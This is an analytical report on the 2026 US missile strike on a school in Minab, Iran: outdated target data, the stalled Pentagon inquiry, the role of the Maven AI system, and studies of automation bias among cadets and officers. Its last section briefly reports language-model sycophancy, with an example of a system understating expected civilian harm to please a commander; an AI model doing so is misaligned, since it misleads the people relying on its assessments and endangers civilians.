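By early 2026, the databases used to prepare the strikes contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Analysts had been unable to update all the entries before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's summary of an earlier CNN report. Neither account makes clear whether the Minab entry had its own warning or fell under a general one. This matters for judging the commanders, because a general warning about hundreds of entries is much easier to disregard than a specific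 one.

Officials also told Bloomberg that Trump's order for an overwhelming air assault shortened the time available for finalising targets. The military had spent about six weeks preparing, but a limited strike, which needs far fewer targets, was still among the options when General Caine met Trump on 18 February. If the staff learned only after that meeting that the first day would require a thousand targets, they had ten days to review them, or about a hundred a day.

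Central Command could have asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, a step that American doctrine leaves optional. The Decoder reports that the command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone started this formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he said it might have struggled to do so because targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

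Officers at Central Command then created the strike coordinates from the DIA's outdated data, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) in March. According to NDTV, the newspaper reported in June that the satellite images used for targeting were seven years old and did not show the school. But images that old would date from about 2019, when the walls had been standing for two years and the football pitch had been there for at least one. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed a school that the officials did not recognise, in which case their age cannot be the whole explanation.

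Military lawyers also had a chance to object. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, reports that they scrutinise Central Command's target lists, and that a building identified as a school would have come off the list. But a lawyer who opened the file would have read about a Guard facility, and would have based any advice on the attack's lawfulness on that incorrect description.

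The last routine check came in the final 24 to 48 hours, when reviewers usually look over the targets once more. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly send the target for further review by computer-vision software, which can compare satellite images in fine detail. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested this for Minab. The order of these steps was a weakness, because a reviewer had to notice something odd before the software compared the images, and there was little to notice without that comparison.

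### The strike and the dead

The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and began calling parents on landline phones. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son, offered a lift to two young relatives who were waiting for their own father, and was at the supermarket ten minutes later when he heard the explosions. The provincial governor said the strike hit at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

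Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, according to officials interviewed by Bloomberg. The Associated Press could not verify the number but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. A Tomahawk crew usually fires from a ship or submarine far out at sea, so the operators had coordinates but could not see the playground. The error was much deadlier because the attack had been moved from night to Saturday morning, a school day, to catch Khamenei. At night, the same wrong coordinates would probably have sent the missiles into an empty building.

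Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out. Iranian authorities gave The New York Times an early toll, which Human Rights Watch repeated in March. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll in early April. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months identifying victims from open sources. Reporters for Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, and one of the reporters described the findings in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's figures in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* and a later Iranian count, reported by Reuters, in *UN mission finds grounds to believe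 US committed war crimes in Iran*.

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab, 28 February | At least 108 bodies, likely an undercount | Not given | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Not given | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | Not given | Human Rights Watch |
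| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 | Associated Press |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 | WBOI |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | The Straits Times |
| Iranian officials, September | More than 150 | Around 120 | The Straits Times |

Airwars has identified 157 victims, which is the firmest minimum count. They include 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. The figure of 182 is probably a mistake. It adds 14 adults to 168 children, but the Associated Press reports 168 as Iran's total for all victims.

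### The Pentagon's inquiry and the UN's

Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, staff had finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which pointed to the same conclusion. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the DIA's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that a separate investigation, under a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage.

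That general submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since. The official said it was delayed because failures that went back years needed further investigation. Meanwhile, the command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not use it to avoid a similar mistake.

Trump at first blamed Iran. In the early summer he said "I don't think it was us", and in July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause. By contrast, less than a month after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon had taken responsibility and explained what happened.

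In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. In September Thomas Massie, a House Republican, had introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that linked the strike to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection.

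The Pentagon did not release its findings before the elections. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news article that draws partly on The Atlantic, reported on 22 November that the causes remained officially unexplained. By 4 December the Pentagon had still not published its findings, and no news outlet had reported any disciplinary action.

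The UN has published more than the Pentagon. Its fact-finding mission on Iran reported on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that US forces aimed at the school building, which it called a clearly identifiable civilian object, without adequately checking what it was. It rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, which is why Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school. That phrase is easy to misread, because the mission did not conclude that US forces set out to kill schoolchildren.

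However, the mission considered the failure reckless rather than merely negligent because, in its view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. If the commanders who approved this strike saw the database warnings that CNN described, those warnings would be strong evidence that they knew of the risk.

Reuters also attributes to the mission the claim that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. The other accounts do not include this claim. If it is correct, somebody had a specific and recent reason to attack the site, and the strike is harder to explain as an old entry that was overlooked in a list of a thousand. The claim needs support from another source before it can be relied on heavily.

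### Did AI cause the error?

Accounts of the strike often treat three separate claims about AI as one: that it chose the school, that it failed to detect the old data, and that officers expected it to.

The evidence does not support the claim that AI chose the school. Analysts appear to have entered the compound in the database before Project Maven began in 2017, and officers at Central Command created the coordinates. A Guard naval base 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz would have been an obvious target for any planner. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no published reporting establishes that an AI system decided on the attack, and Admiral Cooper has said that humans kept the final authority. However, The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested and ranked targets before the war. If the Minab compound was among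 them, the software may have moved a wrong entry up the list, though people had made the entry and approved it.

In March, Albergotti's sources, who were former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, went further. They said AI would have been unlikely to make this error because the military mostly used it to find unknown or moving targets, while this was a fixed site on a list people had compiled over decades. An internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Their account convincingly explains how the error got into the database. But the article appeared less than three weeks after the strike, when little was public about how Central Command had used Maven to review its list.

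Nobody has reported that Maven flagged the old data about the building, so in that sense the AI failed, but it is less clear that the software malfunctioned. If Maven took its description of the building from the official database, it would have displayed the same wrong label that everyone else saw. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack came to light, however, the company built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Maven presumably lacked such a check in February, or had a weaker one. Even if the check was outside Palantir's responsibilities, the school might have survived if somebody had asked for one.

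The claim that people expected Maven to catch such problems is the best supported of the three. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also listed the faulty intelligence, old imagery, shortened preparation and cuts to civilian protection as causes. Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, a large number for anonymous reporting. But "some personnel" could mean a few people or hundreds, and nobody outside the government can check the finding until the inquiry is public.

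AI may also have contributed by increasing the number of targets. Suppose one in every 200 entries on a target list is wrong. A military that strikes 100 targets a day would hit a wrong site every two days on average, while one that strikes 1,000 would hit about five on the first day, before anyone has learned from the first mistake. The real error rate for Iran is unknown. Albergotti thinks automation could make individual strikes more careful but worries that it could also multiply deadly errors.

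CNN's and Bloomberg's explanations are hard to combine. Commanders who knew the data were old and went ahead to save time were not relying on Maven to flag the problem, and officers who did rely on it had presumably not seen the warnings or had not taken them seriously. Perhaps target developers trusted the software while the commanders above them ignored the warnings. Or the commanders may have ignored the warnings because they assumed Maven would catch the worst errors. The interviews that Central Command has restricted could probably settle the matter. Better software or training would help officers who relied on a check that did not exist, but it would do much less for commanders who chose to go ahead despite a warning.

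## Do officers trust AI advice too much?

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike thought some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is correct. People with calibrated trust rely on a system about as much as its accuracy justifies.

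Whether someone is biased depends on the machine's accuracy as well as the person's behavior. In the 2024 comparison, Maven was much less accurate than human analysts, so an analyst who often overruled it was being sensible. If a later version were right 95% of the time, overruling it just as often would be algorithm aversion.

### Errors of omission and commission

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst might overlook a tank because the software drew no box around it, or an officer might assume that a target file is current because nothing flagged it as old. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a box the software drew around a civilian truck.

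People can also trust ordinary software too much. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters based on data from a faulty accounting program, because its managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was wrong.

Aversion can also be dangerous. During a catapult launch from a carrier, a US Navy F/A-18's flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely. The flight manual therefore tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" and monitor the launch, as Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*.

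A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Someone who checks 1,000 labels and finds only one error will probably start to skim. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote that while testing the company's Autopilot he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while reading emails. People can also lose the skills they need to take over when the machine fails. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators found that the autopilot had shut off and the crew had then stalled the aircraft. A confusing series of alarms contributed, but the crash also raised concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions.

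The experimental evidence for this effect is narrower than the argument. In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Because this finding compares constant and varying accuracy, it does not show that people become more careless with every gain in accuracy.

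### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding.

They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's by looking at features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to decide.

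Participants first gave an answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people in the middle and fell to 16% for those at the top. The researchers interpreted this as novices being averse to AI, people with some knowledge relying on it too much, and experts better judging when to trust it.

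However, the curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who corrects a mistake after good advice raises the rate just as much as someone who abandons a correct answer after bad advice. A higher rate therefore shows more reliance on AI, but not whether that reliance was excessive.

The figure for experts is also uncertain. Based on the published coefficients, 16% appears to be the prediction for a perfect score of 1 on the index, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the same equation gives about 19%, close to the rate for complete novices. Few people scored near the top, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The fall after the peak is probably real but smaller than the published figures suggest.

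Among participants who had done poorly in practice, changing an answer on an algorithm's advice improved it about half the time for those with little AI background and nearly 70% of the time for those with a lot. This is better evidence for the value of knowledge because it measures good judgment, not just willingness to change.

Most participants found the task very hard. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, and guessing between the two possible answers would have averaged 2.5. It is not obviously irrational for someone who is guessing to accept advice from a source described as well tested.

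### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who graduate as army officers. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets taking it, offering a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

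They thought the result could go either way. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might delegate too much to a machine, but West Point also teaches its cadets about AI and about making decisions when lives are at stake. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, against 0.25 for the civilians, and were more excited about AI but more doubtful of its accuracy. Among the civilians, those who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Among the cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

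Cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, and civilians in 23%. Cadets responded reasonably to what they were told about the adviser. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer if the adviser was described as extensively tested rather than still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was described as an AI or a person. Civilians did not respond measurably to either the testing status or the type of adviser.

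Kahn and colleagues measured errors using only the AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which they switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
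| Adjusted chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that chance | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |
| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct. The 8.3% and 18.2% cover only rounds with wrong advice, so they are the better guide to what happens when a machine is wrong. Advice was wrong at random about half the time, so counting only those rounds roughly doubles the first pair of rates, to 7.8% and 18.0%. The small remaining difference comes from adjusting the second pair for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores.

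The result for algorithm aversion is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, and far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But they defined following advice as switching to it. People whose first answer was already correct could not switch, and the counts suggest that the researchers recorded them as rejecting the advice.

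The cadets should have received correct advice in about half of their 516 rounds, or about 258. If 229 of those were cases of aversion, they would have rejected correct advice 89% of the time. That is implausible, because they had got 77% of the practice rounds right by themselves. Most of them had probably agreed with the machine from the start. The 45% therefore does not mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost half the time, and the published counts do not show how often they did.

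### Do the results apply to commanders?

A 22-year-old cadet deciding which air force a plane belongs to is in a very different position from a commander approving a list of targets. The cadets had no rank to protect, no superior waiting for an answer and no lives at risk. They were also volunteers, and more than half of those invited did not complete the survey. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and people in the middle or late stages of their careers.

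The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers argue that this three-year gap matters little because both groups saw the same aircraft pictures and the average person still knows little about AI. They may be right, but three years of news about chatbots could have made anyone more wary of AI's confident mistakes. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one academy. A sample of American students from 2025 would have been a much better comparison.

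It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They may have been better at recognising aircraft, since the civilians' practice scores were hardly above chance. The cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for those scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability. West Point's training is another plausible explanation, which the researchers favour but say they cannot prove. Their data offer little support for the idea that knowing about AI helped, since neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once they accounted for which group a person belonged to.

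The experiment did not measure errors of omission. When no advice arrived, participants kept their first answer and moved on, so the lack of a warning could not cause them to miss anything. This is a serious gap because the officers who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence would have made that kind of error.

Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven usually sees the yellow box first and then decides whether it is right. People who have already formed an opinion are probably more resistant to bad advice, so the experiment may understate automation bias in ordinary use. The advice was also wrong half the time, which no military would accept from a real system. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people are less alert with a reliable system. If so, cadets would catch a smaller share of its errors.

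### What senior officers say

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The military will draw many of its generals and admirals from these colleges. Lushenko's shorter account of the survey, the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, reports nearly 100 usable responses and notes that the sample does not represent the military as a whole.

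Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a product at once to find out which affect people's opinions. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war. Nine features varied at random between descriptions, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died, how many soldiers it saved and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust in each technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1.

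Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust, which fell to an average of 0.47 at the highest death toll. Trust rose from 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for the most precise one. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted a system more if it was regulated, and American and international rules had almost the same effect.

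Lushenko concludes that officers will not necessarily trust AI. His figures show conditional trust more than deep suspicion, since even a fully autonomous system scored above the middle of the scale. Some officers were warier, and one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An officer who acted on that literally would show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine however accurate it became.

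The article presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read about a technology that the army was using in a war, not software advising a president. *Trust but Verify* describes the same survey as a study of teamwork between people and machines on the battlefield, which fits the questions better. The survey also recorded what officers said, but did not test what they would do if given a wrong recommendation. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

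A month later he put similar questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. This makes it risky to generalise from West Point to all young officers. The two studies do not contradict each other, though, because cadets may say they would accept an inaccurate system in return for success and still notice when it mislabels an aircraft.

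### How many errors would get through?

One officer in Lushenko's survey wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. If a targeting system is right 95% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers would follow about four of those 50 if they accepted wrong advice at the cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3%, and about nine at the civilians' rate of 18.2%. The confidence intervals are two to six for cadets and roughly eight to eleven for civilians.

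Even for the people in the experiment, these numbers are too low. The rates count only those who gave up a correct answer, not those who were wrong at first, received advice with the same error and had no reason to reconsider. Cadets got 23% of the practice rounds wrong. If they were wrong equally often in the timed rounds, another 11 or 12 of the 50 errors would reach a reviewer who had already made the same mistake, and about 16 would get through instead of four.

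In a real war the number could be higher or lower. The participants could see the aircraft, whereas the officers who reviewed Minab relied on a mistaken file, which doubting the software would not have corrected. But a real target goes through several reviews, which could lower the number. If two people check independently and each misses 8.3% of errors, fewer than one of the 50 should get past both. Two officers who read the same file are not independent, though, and the second may be less careful because the first has already approved the target. The experiment tested one person at a time, so it did not measure how much a second reviewer would help.

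By the same arithmetic, a more accurate system can be worth having even if it makes people careless. Cutting the system's error rate from 5% to 1% reduces the number of wrong recommendations in every 1,000 from 50 to ten. Reviewers would have to follow about 40% of those ten, nearly five times the cadets' rate, for as many errors to get through as before. Better software will therefore usually mean fewer mistaken strikes per thousand recommendations. But if commanders respond by approving five times as many targets, the total number of mistakes could return to its original level.

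### Patriot and Vincennes

The US military had trouble with both kinds of misplaced trust long before Maven. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis system on warships. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles and can guide interceptors towards them. Both can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop, but the Army and Navy used these options very differently.

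The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training was mostly rote drills, and operators remembered the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third friendly-fire incident, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system.

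In some of these incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop. The system misidentified the target and the operator confirmed the engagement, which was an error of commission. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that a chain of human and technical failures had caused the accidents, and it criticised the system's displays, software and operating rules. The Army had taught the operators to react quickly and trust the machine, so it would be unfair to blame only their psychology.

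The Navy encouraged its crews to question Aegis and gave several sailors the job of identifying each radar contact. But on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and its crew had heard warnings of an attack that weekend.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft but that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The West Point study, which shares an author with theirs, goes further and says the crew rejected a correct identification. It uses the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias.

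The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Fogarty found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing. They believed that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, when it was climbing in a civilian air corridor. Senior officers made similar errors in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, first said that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty put its speed at between 400 and 475 and found that it had stayed in the corridor.

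The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the Navy's own account, explains how the crew came to think the plane was military. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code. Aegis picked up a civilian code from Flight 655 soon after take-off, but an operator also saw a military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas and mistakenly attached it to the airliner. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence accepted that one plane was sending both codes because Iranian military aircraft were known to do so. He also had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the room was dark, the flight was late and there was a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the sailor reported that no flight was due. The captain then heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

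On this evidence, the crew misread Aegis's data rather than overruling it out of distrust. The data were correct, but the civilian code Aegis supplied did not rule out a military aircraft, so the system had not conclusively identified an airliner. The false identification came from a real signal that a person had matched to the wrong plane. The crew thought they were acting on what Aegis showed them, and had even tried to check.

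The endorsements to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) approved its findings with some modifications and called for an administrative censure to be withdrawn. More scepticism might have stopped the Patriot operators from confirming a false target. The Vincennes crew needed to read the altitude correctly and notice that the military code came from the airfield.

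## When does human review of AI advice catch errors?

Human review catches an error when the reviewer has information the AI system lacked, has the time and skill to use it, and can reject the advice without angering a superior. An armed force's procedures, databases, staffing and training largely determine whether these conditions hold, long before anyone opens a target file. An average officer in a well-run headquarters may therefore catch more errors than a careful officer in a badly run one.

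Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval can become a formality for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An organisation can teach its staff to defer to a system, as the US Army did with its Patriot crews. Office software can have the same effect less noticeably. If staff have to write an explanation to reject a recommendation but can accept it with one click, they will accept it when they are tired.

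One remedy is to have reviewers write down their own judgement before the software shows its recommendation. A reviewer who has just written that a building is a school will probably think hard before approving a strike on it as a naval facility. Experiments outside the military give this some support. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people accepted an AI's wrong suggestions less often when using its advice took extra steps, such as choosing between seeing its suggestion and seeing its level of confidence.

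In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered reasoning puzzles, rated their confidence from one to five and then saw an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence rating and 35.9% at the highest. The link held after the researchers controlled for whether the AI was right, so confident people were probably rejecting good advice as well as bad. Everyone in this analysis answered first, so it cannot measure how much answering first helped. The West Point cadets also answered first, and some still followed wrong advice.

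Asking people to reflect has had mixed results. In a diabetes-prediction study by Li and colleagues, cited in *First Impressions* (2026), explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who got reflective questions thought more critically about the AI's suggestions, yet still tended to follow the wrong ones. Asking people about their confidence had little effect. A headquarters would probably do better to require a specific answer, such as "warehouse, no civilians seen", which a supervisor can later compare with the final decision.

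Staff do part of the work twice if they give their own answer before seeing the software's. Analysts cannot search every satellite image this way, but they could do it at the validation stage, when fewer candidates remain, or on a random sample. If Maven hid its yellow boxes on one image in twenty, work on those images would be slower, but a command would have a running count of what its analysts and the software each miss.

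### Several checks on one file

Adding reviewers helps only if they have access to different information. At Minab, everyone who opened the file would have read the same outdated description, because the 2019 correction was in a separate database.

Suppose a careful reader could spot half of the errors in a set of files, and the other half come from false records underlying the files. If three reviewers work independently and each misses a fifth of the visible errors, fewer than one in a hundred of those errors will get past all three. But the reviewers will miss every error that comes from a false record, so just over 50% of all errors will get through. Adding a fourth reviewer barely changes that figure. Adding a second source that exposes half of the false records cuts it to about 25%.

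The second source could be a recent satellite image or an internet search. Staff in a hurry may not look for one unless they have to, so a command could put an expiry date on its intelligence. After two years, say, the system would block a target until someone had checked it against new evidence. A warning is weaker because commanders can bypass it, as they did before the Iran war. Analysts should have to attach the new image or document to renew an entry, since an expiry date would fail if they only had to sign.

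This would cause the most trouble at the start of a war, when thousands of entries might have expired and the commander would have to choose between a delay and a shorter list.

Reviewers also need to know how sure the previous person was. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) found that the Joint Staff had added standard terms for confidence to more of its publications but had not set how confident intelligence staff must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. An assessment of "probably a barracks" could therefore meet the standard at one command but not at another. The same office issued a classified advisory on the subject, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, sixteen days before the Iran war.

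### How many approvals in a day?

A reviewer with the right evidence still needs time to read it. A goal like the Army's 1,000 decisions an hour rewards people for finishing reviews, whether or not they find errors. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, note a concern that decision-support systems may worsen action bias, the preference for doing something over doing nothing. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that existing reviews were not designed for the pace of the Iran campaign. But a command can make more time for review by assigning more reviewers and starting earlier.

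A cap on approvals would depend on how long a reviewer needs for each target. If each target needs half an hour, a reviewer could approve at most 20 in a ten-hour shift. Twenty reviewers could then approve 400 a day, which would have been enough for an average day of the Iran campaign but not for its first day.

But staff can review fixed sites in advance. On the same assumptions, five reviewers could have spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in the last ten days before the war. Half an hour is enough to look at a recent image and search for the address, though not to rebuild the target's file. If nobody had even that long, the cause was more a lack of people assigned to the job at Central Command than a lack of days.

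A cap is hardest to apply to moving targets, because a missile launcher may fire before a reviewer is free. Commanders would need an exemption for urgent targets, and staff under pressure would learn to overuse it. A cap also doesn't ensure that reviewers use the half hour.

Other proposals would take even more time. The policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) recommends that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. With three stages, 1,000 targets would need 3,000 reviews, or 150 shifts at the rate above. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) recommends compulsory human checkpoints when a fight reaches set levels of escalation, and would let machines do more in urgent, lower-risk cases. This would take less time, but somebody would have to judge the risk before the review that is meant to reveal it.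 Neither work reports a trial of its proposal.

### Practice without the system

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that staff who repeatedly defer to a system may lose the ability to make complex assessments by themselves (deskilling), but they give no measurements. The Air France crash suggests that pilots can lose skills this way, but a targeting analyst's work is very different from flying.

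Armed forces could respond by holding exercises without the system. Staff would label images with no boxes on them, estimate civilian harm by hand and build a target list from raw reports. The argument for this relies on the same analogy with pilots. Commanders would have a reason to skip these exercises, because they would take days away from training with Maven and make units look slow.

The 18th Airborne Corps could supply the missing measurements of its analysts' skill by repeating the 2024 comparison between them and Maven every year. A drop in the analysts' scores would show that they were losing skill before a jammed network forced them to work without Maven.

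A military can lose skills, or never acquire them, for reasons unrelated to software, and exercises without Maven don't help an office that has no analysts to send. Officials from 14 parts of the Pentagon told DoD OIG that they had struggled to hire and train qualified people for civilian-protection work, which requires skills such as targeting and analysis of the civilian environment. Hiring was slow, and the personnel system had no codes to identify people who already had the skills.

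Yee-Kuang Heng, who writes about decisions to go to war, suggests that intelligence-sharing partnerships and links between agencies may also limit deskilling. An allied service that still does its own analysis could provide a second source, which a shared database cannot.

### Someone to argue against the target

Language models are also prone to sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that plays down expected civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate a commander's mission. Researchers have observed sycophancy in experiments with advanced models, but the memo cites no military case.

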